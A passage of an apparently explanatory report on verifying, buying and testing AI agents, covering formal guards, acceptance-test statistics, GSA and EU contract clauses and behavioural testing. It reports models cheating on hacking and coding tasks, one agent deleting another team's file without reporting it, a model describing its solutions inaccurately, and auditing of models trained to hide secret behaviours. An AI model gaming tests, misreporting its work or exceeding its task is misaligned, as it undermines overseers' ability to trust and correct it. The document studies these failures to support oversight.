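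For example, the shop could add a final step that replaces any negative total with zero, and make that step the only way for a price to reach a customer. Every total that leaves this step is zero or more, which proves that no customer can see a negative price. This holds however complicated the rest of the program is, even if it includes an AI model that nobody understands. The guarantee lasts as long as nothing can alter or bypass the final step.

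Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible proof checker, whether it ever accepts a false theorem. But people can prove that a particular checker never does, even when it is serious software. Con-leche's developers have such a proof for their checker, relative to set theory, because they designed the program with the proof in mind.

Gumbau Mezquita discusses similar safeguards and objects that a fixed guard blocks some of what the agent could do, and that requiring the agent to prove each action safe before taking it blocks safe actions whose safety is too hard to prove. These are real drawbacks, but many overseers would gladly accept them. He also acknowledges that his theorems can't predict whether any particular system will misbehave.

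The harder problem with guards is deciding what they should enforce. "No negative prices" is a precise rule, but nobody has an equally precise version of "do no harm to customers".

### Checking without understanding

A verification gap is different from a lack of explanation. The result of the Riemann proof can be checked almost completely, but there is still no full account of the proof that a mathematician could read. Rubinstein has been writing a guide with the help of AI models. The second version, from November 22, runs to 265 pages and rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Three days later, a group at Anthropic posted a far shorter version of the Lean proof, which also passed every check but is still about 76,000 lines of code.

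Torres describes a contrasting case in which people could read the proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof written by a human, Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems with it.

Some mathematicians think verification without understanding is not enough. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no person understands the proof or can answer for it. This is a serious objection about the purpose of mathematics. The association's other objection, that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty, is much weaker because human review doesn't provide full certainty either. Pesce notes that twelve referees spent four years on Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture and reported that they were 99% certain.

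In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority because he has not convinced himself by studying them. Most people rely on authority in the same way for most of science. This authority is unusually good because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and Rubinstein has published his scripts for doing so.

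Explanations still help overseers decide where to look. Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, asks what happens if AI produces answers that people can't or don't understand. One consequence is that physicists can copy the detector's design but have little idea which parts they can safely change. But an explanation can't replace a check. The shop's agent could explain clearly and accurately how it restored the discount without mentioning the customer file.

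### The case for public checks

Taylor thinks governments should do much more to build checks outside mathematics. He helped set up the US government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and runs the company Axiomatic AI, so he may have a commercial interest in how governments test and buy AI. He argues that AI capabilities are growing quickly while the capacity to check them is not. Anyone can download a machine-checked proof and verify it, but he says checking in engineering, biotechnology and defence has fallen behind.

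Taylor compares current practice with testing a silicon wafer only at the end of the production line, which shows that it failed but not where. Chip makers measure at each step, while they can still act on what they find. He wants engineers from CAISI to work inside AI companies similarly, and the centre to publish a set of standard tests alongside its classified ones. Federal agencies could then require sellers to show which constraints they had checked, by what method and with what uncertainty. He points to FIPS 140, the government's standard for encryption products, which has had a validation programme since 1995. He credits the standard with creating a market for trustworthy encryption products.

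One objection to public tests is that they show developers and attackers what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptography settled this long ago, since the algorithms that protect federal systems are public. But a behavioural test can lose its value once a developer trains a model on the questions, while a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works because its security depends on a secret key. CAISI could publish its methods and keep some of the questions secret, which would preserve much of what Taylor wants.

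Public standards would make results easier to compare and give outsiders something to check, although auditors often can't get the access they need to gather the required evidence. Standards would help less with what evaluations miss. Taylor wants published evaluations to include a figure for how much remains unmeasured, but nobody yet knows how to calculate it for an agent that can run any command.

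## Buying a system on the strength of its test results

Many organisations get their AI agents from outside suppliers, so the acceptance test is often their best chance to find out what an agent does before it reaches real customers and data. Buyers developed their acceptance process for software that does only what a programmer wrote.

Suppose the online shop buys an agent to maintain its pricing program. The purchase has five steps:

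1. The shop writes its requirements. For example, the agent must repair reported pricing bugs within an hour and must never open the customer database.
2. The shop and the supplier agree on an acceptance test, with a set of trial bugs and a pass mark.
3. If the agent passes, the shop signs off, which usually means that it pays for the agent and puts it to work.
4. During a warranty period, the supplier fixes defects at its own cost. A defect is a departure from the requirements.
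5. Later changes go through change control. Whoever wants a change describes it, and both sides assess and approve it before it takes effect.

A buyer who relies on this process assumes that they can list their requirements, that the tests resemble real use, that the delivered system will remain the same as the one tested, and that a system with good results achieved them by acceptable means. All four assumptions are less reliable when the system searches for its own strategies.

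### Where the premises fail

Nobody can show that a list of forbidden strategies is complete, and gaps in a contract's list cost money. A warranty covers departures from the requirements, so an agent that meets every requirement but defeats their purpose is not defective under the warranty. If the agent adds a line of code that returns $27 only for three items at $10, the supplier can point out that the code passes the agreed test. A general term such as "repairs must be suitable for their purpose" would help the shop's lawyers afterwards, but it is no easier to test than "fix the bug properly".

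Tests can also differ from real use in important ways. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that an AI model's ability is uneven even across tasks that look alike. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly. An agent may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Even if it doesn't, a trial copy of the shop's computer system probably contains no real customer records, so the trial can't show what the agent would do with them.

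The system may change after the test because many agents rely on a model that another company runs. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30 and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead. A business that had tested its agent on the old model had 61 days to find out whether the new one was good enough. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became too eager to please its users. An agent that keeps notes from earlier runs also changes a little every day, without anyone proposing a change for the buyer and seller to approve.

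A good test result doesn't show that the system used an acceptable method, since an agent can make a correct repair and leak a customer file in the process. With ordinary software, the programmer decides the method before the acceptance test, and the buyer can ask someone to read the code. An agent chooses its method again in every run, including runs after the buyer has signed off.

### How much a clean record proves

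Suppose the shop's inspectors watch 122 runs, checking both the result and how the agent reached it, and find nothing wrong. Let p be the share of all runs in which the agent does something unacceptable. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 122 are clean is (1 − p)¹²².

The inspectors can then calculate how high p could be before their clean record became very unlikely. Setting (1 − p)¹²² = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.024. If the true rate were above 2.4%, 122 clean runs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time, so 2.4% is a 95% upper bound. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of clean runs, gives about 2.5%.

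A bound of 2.5% still allows 2,500 bad runs in 100,000 uses. Rare behaviour can easily escape the test and then appear many times in service:

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 122 runs miss it | Expected occurrences in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 runs | 0.085 | 2,000 |
| Once in 100 runs | 0.293 | 1,000 |
| Once in 1,000 runs | 0.885 | 100 |
| Once in 10,000 runs | 0.988 | 10 |

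The shop needs about 3,000 clean runs to bring the upper bound down to one in 1,000, and about 300,000 to bring it down to one in 100,000. The larger figure is three times the number of runs the agent will perform in service. No buyer will pay for that, so the real test for very rare behaviour is the agent's use after the purchase.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every bad run they see. If they recognise only half, the bound from 122 apparently clean runs is nearly 5% instead of 2.4%. If they check only the prices, they will miss every bad run that ends with correct prices, and the bound does not cover those runs.

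### Estimating how many strategies are still to come

The shop may also want to know how likely the agent is to do something, good or bad, that none of the test runs showed. The inspectors can estimate this with the Good-Turing method. They sort the runs by strategy and count those whose strategy appeared exactly once. Dividing that count by the total number of runs gives roughly the chance that the next run will show a new strategy.

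The share of runs whose strategy appeared in no other run is an estimate of the chance that the next run will use a new strategy. Each of those runs would have surprised someone who had seen all the others, and the next run is in almost the same position as a run picked at random from the existing ones. If 12 of 1,000 runs used a strategy that no other run used, the estimate is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

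That figure could be a long way off. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same estimate for another purpose, to study errors about facts that appear only once in a model's training data. They give a guarantee, which they derive from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz. Let M be the true chance of a new strategy, GT the Good-Turing estimate, N the number of runs, and γ the risk of error that the buyer accepts. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ:

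|M − GT| ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

The 1/N term allows for a small difference between the average values of M and GT, and the other term allows for chance variation in both. With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, γ is 0.05 and ln(4/γ) is about 4.38. The other term is then 2.42 × √0.00438, or about 0.160, and adding 1/1,000 gives 0.161. The estimated chance of a new strategy is 1.2%, but the true chance is only guaranteed to be within about 16 percentage points of that, so it could be anything from zero to about 17%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 257,000 runs.

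This guarantee has to hold however the agent's strategies are distributed, so it is usually too pessimistic. If the buyer can pay for a second batch, the inspectors can list every strategy in the first 1,000 runs, then watch 1,000 more and count the runs whose strategy is not on the list. If there are 12, a standard calculation puts the chance that a run uses an unlisted strategy between about 0.6% and 2.1%, with 95% confidence. The second batch gives a much more useful answer because the list stays fixed while the inspectors count.

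A related method estimates how many strategies have not yet appeared. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have not yet seen, and *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies it to fragments of instructions that change how a model behaves. If f₁ strategies appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, the method estimates that at least f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)) have not appeared. With 12 seen once and 5 seen twice, the estimate is at least 12 × 11/(2 × 6) = 11 unseen strategies.

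Neither method shows how much harm a missing strategy would do. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that an unsampled item could have an unexpectedly large effect. One of the shop's eleven missing strategies might be to publish the customer file, and the other ten might be harmless ways of restoring a discount.

The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how the inspectors group the runs. If they count any difference in the commands as a new strategy, almost every run is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. If they use only two groups, runs that fixed the bug and runs that did not, the estimate is probably zero. The shop should therefore choose the groups before the test, based on which differences it would want to know about. For example, it could group runs by the files the agent changed and the outside services the agent contacted.

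All these calculations assume that the runs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An agent that learns from its work breaks this assumption, because later runs depend on earlier ones and the agent in use is no longer the one that was tested. Switching to a new model also breaks it, and a change in the agent's surroundings can too. Suppose the agent skips a safety check only when the shop's computers are slow, which never happens at night but affects 2% of runs during the December sales. The shop could test the agent every night for a year without seeing the problem.

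### What public buyers ask for

Governments buy a great deal of software and can write their terms into contracts. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use and monitor it afterwards. This category covers AI that plays a major part in decisions about people's rights or safety. M-25-22, on buying AI, directs agencies to secure the means to monitor and evaluate what they buy, and encourages them to ask for notice before a supplier adds new AI features.

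These memoranda instruct agencies, but the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has written a clause that binds suppliers directly. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its regulations, which allows officials to use it before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026.

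*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the final clause covers agents, chatbots and other products in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was broader and was meant for all contracts for AI capabilities. A scheduling system that learned by trial and error, without a language model, could find unanticipated strategies and still fall outside the final clause.

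The clause lets the government run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with the problem. Zava adds that the government can run these tests on the system as deployed and configured for its own use, and that the supplier must use its best efforts to provide the tools.

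Public buyers in the European Union can use a set of model contractual clauses, which a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. Their use is voluntary. There is a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter one for other systems. The full version and the GSA clause approach the same problems differently:

| | GSA clause | EU model clauses, full version |
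|---|---|---|
| Testing | The government may run its own tests on the deployed system | The supplier tests the system before delivery, in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks |
| Logs | The supplier provides a summary of the actions that the system records | The system must record events automatically while it runs |
| Changes | The supplier reports a harmful change within seven days of identifying it, and makes reasonable efforts to give the buyer time to try a replacement model | The supplier keeps reviewing and managing risks throughout the contract |
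| Incidents | The supplier reports a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | The supplier corrects any failure to meet the clauses and informs the buyer |

The GSA clause gives the buyer a stronger right to test after delivery, while the EU clauses require the supplier to do more of the work before delivery. The GSA approach to testing seems better for unanticipated strategies. The EU clauses require the supplier to address known and reasonably foreseeable risks, which would not include a strategy that nobody anticipated. The GSA clause lets the government add new tests at any time, although it still depends on someone thinking of the right test.

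The GSA clause is weaker on incidents and changes. The 72-hour duty begins with a violation, but a strategy that exploits a loophole may not violate anything. The seven-day duty begins when the supplier identifies a change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or worsens performance. A supplier that never tests for these effects will have little to report, so the duty encourages prompt reporting more than careful testing.

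The supplier has to make only "reasonable efforts" to give the buyer time to try a replacement model, with a minimum of 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava points out that the terms are looser still when a third party controls the old model's retirement. The supplier then has to pass on the news within five business days and make its best efforts to give access to the new model when it becomes available.

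### Testing again and reporting more

The obvious remedy for a changing system is to repeat the acceptance test after each change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that findings from audits of leading AI developers state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. The same approach would suit acceptance tests. The shop's sign-off could name the model version, the agent's tools, the files it can reach and the kinds of bugs in the test. If the supplier replaced the model, the sign-off would expire and the shop would have to test the agent again.

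This would be an improvement, but it could take a lot of time. If an inspector needs ten minutes to check a run, 3,000 runs take 500 hours, or more than twelve weeks of full-time work, and the GSA clause provides 15 days for a minor version. Most buyers would have to repeat a small test after minor changes and save the large one for a new model or wider permissions. Old tests also mainly show whether the new agent has the old faults. Zava advises buyers to keep their own cases and their own method of judging results, because without them buyers can't make use of the time they have to evaluate a new version.

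The inspectors need records to judge the system's routes, so a right to see the logs is worth having even if nothing goes wrong. Some laws also require suppliers to keep logs, but a contract can specify which ones the buyer gets. The summary that the GSA clause requires covers the agent's intermediate actions, the models it used, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The supplier must provide these only to the extent that the system performs and records such functions. If a required capability does not exist when the government awards the contract, the supplier can offer an interim method and make its best efforts to develop the capability. Zava suggests asking for one summary during the trial to see what is missing, which takes little effort and could save a buyer from paying for access to records that the system does not keep.

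Buyers can also ask for an independent audit. Brundage and colleagues propose graded levels of assurance for these audits and recommend that governments require them when buying systems, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. An auditor could examine evidence that a supplier would not show to every customer, but would face the same statistical limits as the buyer.

Incident notices could help more with rare behaviour than any of these remedies, because they pool the experience of many buyers. Suppose 50 shops each use the same agent 2,000 times. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs will turn up about 100 times across all the shops, but only about twice in each. Each shop might dismiss its two cases as oddities. If the shops report them and the supplier has to circulate the reports, someone can see that the same behaviour is recurring across shops.

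For this to work, the contract has to define an incident more broadly than a breach. It could include any run in which the agent reached data, money or computers that its task did not require, even if no rule forbade it. Suppliers may object that a very broad definition would produce many trivial reports, and they would be right. Limiting the duty to report to a few kinds of access seems a reasonable compromise.

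### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues propose a standard that would apply before and after a purchase. They oppose the idea that whether people may use a model should depend on understanding its internal workings, which they call the open-box fallacy. They argue that a hospital relies on examinations, monitoring, liability and the power to stop a surgeon from practising, and doesn't need a theory of how the surgeon thinks. They want similar arrangements for AI, with permission for a particular use instead of for a model in general.

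Their standard, Verification Coverage, has six components:

| Component | What the buyer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Domain Coverage | How much of the real use falls within the authorised purpose? |
| Verifier Strength | Can someone check the outputs, and does the check still work as the model becomes more capable? |
| Monitoring Maturity | Is there a sound plan for detecting failures and drift after release? |
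| Accountability Clarity | Is a named person or organisation responsible? |
| Contestability | Can the people affected get reasons and appeal? |
| Revocation Readiness | Are there agreed triggers and procedures for restricting or withdrawing the system? |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

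If the shop has everything except a plan for withdrawing the agent, the average is 5/6, but the minimum is 0, so the shop isn't allowed to use the agent. A supplier can't make up for the missing plan with an excellent test score. Passing all six only allows the buyer to consider the system, and someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The rule is strict. Konrad and colleagues rate the existing arrangements for AI in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each component, and give every field at least one low rating. In medicine the weak point is monitoring. They cite a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 62 had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release. If buyers treated every low rating as a zero, they could not rely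 on existing arrangements in any of the five fields, and suppliers would have to fill the gaps.

Critics may say that the standard repackages the EU's AI Act and NIST's guidance on AI risk. Konrad and colleagues reply that existing rules do not produce a headline report to set beside a model's capability scores, or let the weakest component determine the overall result. The second point is more important, because scoring a system by its weakest component encourages suppliers to work on what is missing instead of raising an average by improving whatever is easiest to improve.

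Another objection is that a score creates false precision. The six separate answers reduce that danger because a reader can see which one is missing. But a supplier can still earn a 1 for a monitoring plan that seems sound but covers the wrong thing. For example, the shop's agent could stay within its purpose, have a named manager and a monitoring plan for pricing errors, and still copy the customer file to a public website. Independent assessors might catch this, but only if they asked about it.

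Verification Coverage is therefore more useful after an unanticipated strategy has done some damage than before. An overcharged customer can appeal, and the appeal may be the first sign of the special case for three items at $10. A plan for withdrawing the agent then limits how many other customers pay the wrong price. These are good reasons to adopt the standard, but it cannot replace testing what the agent does.

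### What smaller suppliers can afford

All of these remedies cost money, and much of the cost doesn't depend on the supplier's size. Checking three thousand test runs takes the same amount of work whether a firm has ten customers or ten thousand. A small firm also has less power over the company that provides its model.

When GSA published its first draft, Baker Botts, a law firm, gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI provider complied with every part of the clause, although it uses the provider's model under standard online terms that it cannot negotiate. Commenting on the next draft, PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens. It also said the duties that would pass to developers of open-weight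 models, whose parameters anyone can download, were unworkable.

GSA changed several of the terms. Will reports that suppliers must now use their "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors, and that duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. If the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failure, the supplier owes at most 25% of the affected order toward the cost of shutting the system down. These changes help, but in the example the AI provider would process the department's documents, so the small company would still have to pass the duties on to a provider that can refuse to negotiate.

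The concessions also leave the buyer with less protection. If the supplier promises only its best efforts and the provider promises nothing, nobody guarantees that the department will have time to test a replacement model. The standard that Konrad and colleagues propose would worsen this conflict, because it places the duties on whoever builds a model into a sensitive use, often a smaller company than the model's developer.

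The objection is strongest against duties that a small supplier can't perform without the provider's cooperation, and much weaker against a duty to keep records of the supplier's own agent or to report what the agent did. Governments could reduce the burden by negotiating once with each large provider, testing widely used models centrally, and sharing the results with every supplier. Suppliers would still have to test their own tools and permissions, since the same model can behave differently in another product.

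Buyers can also match the amount of testing they require to the damage an agent could do. An agent that can edit only a copy of the pricing program, and whose changes a person reviews before they go live, doesn't need 3,000 test runs. A small supplier could compete for that contract by offering an agent with narrow permissions and showing that the restrictions hold. If the shop wants an agent that can change live prices and read customer records, it should expect to pay for more testing, and some small suppliers will not be able to provide it.

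## Testing for behaviour that nobody listed

A behavioural test evaluates a system by what it does in chosen situations, without looking inside it. Even though the tester chooses the situations and decides what counts as a failure, the test can still catch a strategy that nobody foresaw if it checks for the harm instead of the method, if it puts the system in many different situations, or if somebody reads what the system did.

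### Checking the route as well as the result

AISI's hacking exercises ask a model to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated environment. Checking only the flag doesn't show whether the model broke in or got the answer some other way. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* explains that each exercise has clear rules and a defined path to the solution, so a reviewer can compare that path with the transcript. GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%.

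Checking how models complete tasks can change a test's result considerably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited the runs of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks for the security firm Dreadnode. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. Excluding those cheated passes, the average falls to 26.1%.

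About 15% of all runs therefore passed by cheating. NIST had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of its records from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Different models and conditions could explain much of the difference, but reviewers may also have missed cases. NIST used an automated tool to search the transcripts, and people then confirmed each successful cheat that it reported. This check removes false alarms but can't recover cases the tool overlooked, and NIST warns that there may be some.

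A reviewer who looks only for known cheats, like a designer who lists forbidden strategies, can miss the ones nobody thought of. In the pricing task, the shop could instead ask its reviewers to mark any step the owner might object to. They would raise more false alarms, but they might notice that the agent had copied the customer file.

### One property test, from rule to verdict

Reading transcripts is slow, but the shop can check the agent's work automatically if it can state something that must be true however the agent does the task. Programmers call this a property. For prices, the property might be that every order of three or more items costs 90% of the full amount. A test that tries random orders will soon expose code that gives the discount only to three items at $10.

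Properties can also cover an agent's effects on its surroundings. Faisal describes a case from Gray Swan's tests in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of ready-made software components that several teams use. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not file a report. The following test would catch this. Its figures are invented, except for the 9,100 MB.

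1. **Write the rule.** The agent must free at least 10,000 MB without harming another team's work.
2. **Make it exact.** Every file that another team is using at the start of the run must still be in the same place at the end, with the same contents.
3. **Build a situation.** The tester fills a private copy of the cache with files and makes sure that the unused ones add up to more than 10,000 MB, so that an acceptable solution exists.
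4. **Record the starting state.** A separate program, which the agent cannot change, lists the files in use and calculates a fingerprint of each. A fingerprint is a short code that will almost certainly be different if the contents change.
5. **Run the agent and compare.** The program looks for each listed file again and recalculates its fingerprint.

| File | Size | In use by another team? | After the run |
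|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,100 MB | Yes | Missing |
| B | 6,400 MB | No | Unchanged |
| C | 4,200 MB | No | Unchanged |
| D | 1,300 MB | No | Missing |

The agent has freed 10,400 MB, so it passes a test of the result. It fails the property test because file A is missing. Deleting B and C would have freed 10,600 MB and passed both tests.

The tester did not need to know how the agent would remove file A. The verdict would be the same whether the agent typed a delete command, wrote a script or shortened the time that the cache keeps old files. The private copy also prevents a false alarm, since no other team can delete its own file during the run. The tester can generate hundreds of caches with different files and owners. If a cache causes a failure, the tester can keep it for later tests.

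The weakness is that someone has to think of the property. An agent that published file A on the internet and left the original in place would still satisfy this one. Catching that would require a separate rule about outside connections. Properties work best for things the owner can name and count, such as files, payments, permissions and messages.

### Changing one feature at a time

When an agent does something odd in a test, the tester still has to find out why. Changing the situation and repeating the test can help, as swapping the tax rates helped separate misreading from exploitation. If an agent stops deleting messages once the instructions are clearer, ambiguity was probably the cause.

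AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports a very large study of this kind. The researchers built 11 test environments with 12 features they could switch on or off. They called six of the features strategic because these would matter to a system pursuing its own goals. Examples are a conflict with its operators, a threat to its continued operation, and monitoring. The other six included the date of the scenario and explicit instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour.

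Twelve switches give 4,096 combinations in each environment, so AISI set the switches at random instead of running every combination. It ran more than 600,000 evaluations on 23 models. To estimate the effect of a threat, for example, researchers can compare the runs with a threat to those without one. The other eleven switches vary in the same way in both groups, so their effects tend to cancel out.

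AISI measured the rate of unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that violate norms or people's intentions. Strategic features explained roughly half of the changes in this rate overall, and between about 30% and 70% for many individual models. The two strongest features were giving the model an explicit aim and implying that the people involved had different aims. Each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%, or a rate of 50% to 60%.

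Telling a model not to do things that people would disapprove of also had a relatively large effect, as did telling it whether to act independently or consult someone. AISI found no clear overall trend with capability, but some evidence that more capable models respond more strongly to a conflict of goals.

AISI concludes that alarming cases from earlier tests were partly signs of real misalignment in those situations, not just one-off failures. The evidence supports a modest version of this conclusion. The even split between strategic and other features depends on which twelve features the researchers chose, as AISI acknowledges. The evidence also doesn't show why a conflict of goals has an effect. A model might be pursuing its own aim, or the conflict might make an opportunity to delete messages more noticeable. These explanations predict different behaviour in untested situations.

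Testers can use the same approach to check whether a remedy works. Kouremetis ran the hacking tasks with three versions of the instructions, ranging from a neutral version to one that listed forbidden behaviour and said cheating would mean automatic failure. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure, so counting only web searches would have overstated how well the instructions worked.

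The instructions seemed to increase cheating in four models. That result needs repeating, because the study's 1,518 runs amount to one for each combination of model, task and instruction. Each model had only 23 runs under each version, so a few chance differences could produce an apparent increase.

### Tasks that tempt an agent to cheat

An agent may behave well in a test because it had no opportunity to do otherwise. Testers can create that opportunity by planting a shortcut, such as a readable answer file that the rules forbid the agent to use. If the software records any use of the shortcut, no person or other model has to judge the run. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable shortcuts to a widely used set of command-line tasks. Testers can also use these tasks to check whether a warning prevents only the cheats it mentions or also ones its author did not anticipate.

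Gray Swan's tracker measures cheating on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and had results for 20 models in early December 2026. It counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect as cheating. The table combines rates from the tracker with rates from the same test published in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

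| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough that a buyer choosing between models should take them seriously, but each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would also score 0.8%. If the buyer's work resembled that scenario, the relevant rate would be 20%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also makes it harder for buyers to check whether a scenario resembles their work.

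A planted shortcut is also a route that the tester thought of. If an agent resists it, that is evidence about unlisted routes only if agents that resist planted shortcuts tend to resist others too, and some evidence suggests we shouldn't rely on this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of trap tasks, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did exploit real, unplanned flaws in the scoring of one task. peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak scoring to a similar extent, and that Fable 5.2 has improved mainly on recognisable traps. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

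Some of Fable 5.2's cheating on the trap tasks was easy to miss. At first peralice thought the automatic grader had flagged the model by mistake, because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked honest. But the code used slightly different numbers from the ones in the descriptions.

### Letting AI systems search for odd behaviour

People can write and read only so many tests, but an AI auditor can hold hundreds of conversations with the model it is testing, follow up anything strange, and propose an explanation. To measure how well this works, researchers train a model to have a particular fault, without telling the auditor what it is, and count how often the auditor finds it.

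Anthropic published results for three such agents in 2025, when it was using them to help examine Claude 4:

- A red-teaming agent, which looks for any worrying behaviour by provoking it, found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted.
- An evaluation agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had described. In 88% of attempts, its test could tell a model with the behaviour from one without it.
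- An investigator agent tried to discover a secret goal that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, often because it settled on an early idea and stuck to it. Running many investigators and combining their findings raised this to 42%.

The red-teaming agent's score is the most relevant to behaviour that nobody has listed, because nobody told the agent what to look for. Its score of seven out of ten is encouraging but imprecise. Even if the ten behaviours had been a random sample of faults, which they were not, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Anthropic also cautions that implanted faults may differ from natural ones. A person still had to read through the many suspicious transcripts the agent produced.

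Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The 56 versions cover every combination.

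The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an additional tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and configuration, or 896 for each configuration.

Three of the tools let the auditor write the first words of the model's answer, get the model to write the user's next message, or have the model continue plain text outside a conversation. In the versions with a helper, another AI model writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results together.

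| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| User's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| First words of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

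The tools made almost no difference until a helper supplied varied prompts, so variety seems to matter more than the tool. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. With plain text and a helper, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. It gained much less on models trained on conversations, and most of that gain disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confession.

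Although Petri's average was low, it helped the auditor find models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 when the auditor could only talk to the model. For a behaviour related to animal welfare, it reduced the successes from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Petri's standard instructions cover a narrow range of scenarios, so an overseer would do better to use it alongside other methods than in place of them.

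They also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the auditor. The auditor sometimes hardly used the tool, and sometimes could not pick out the useful results or interpret them. A tool tested by itself can therefore look more useful than it will be in an audit.

Even the best configuration failed in 42% of attempts, and the scoring was generous. In a real audit, nobody knows which of ten guesses is right, or whether there is a fault to find. However, Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it was new, and better auditors are now available, so the exact percentages will soon be out of date. The advantage of varied prompts may last longer.

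### What tests of single agents miss

All the tests so far examine an agent working alone. Many agents now work in teams and read one another's results, which can change their behaviour even when the model and its instructions stay the same. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. When agents built on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated.

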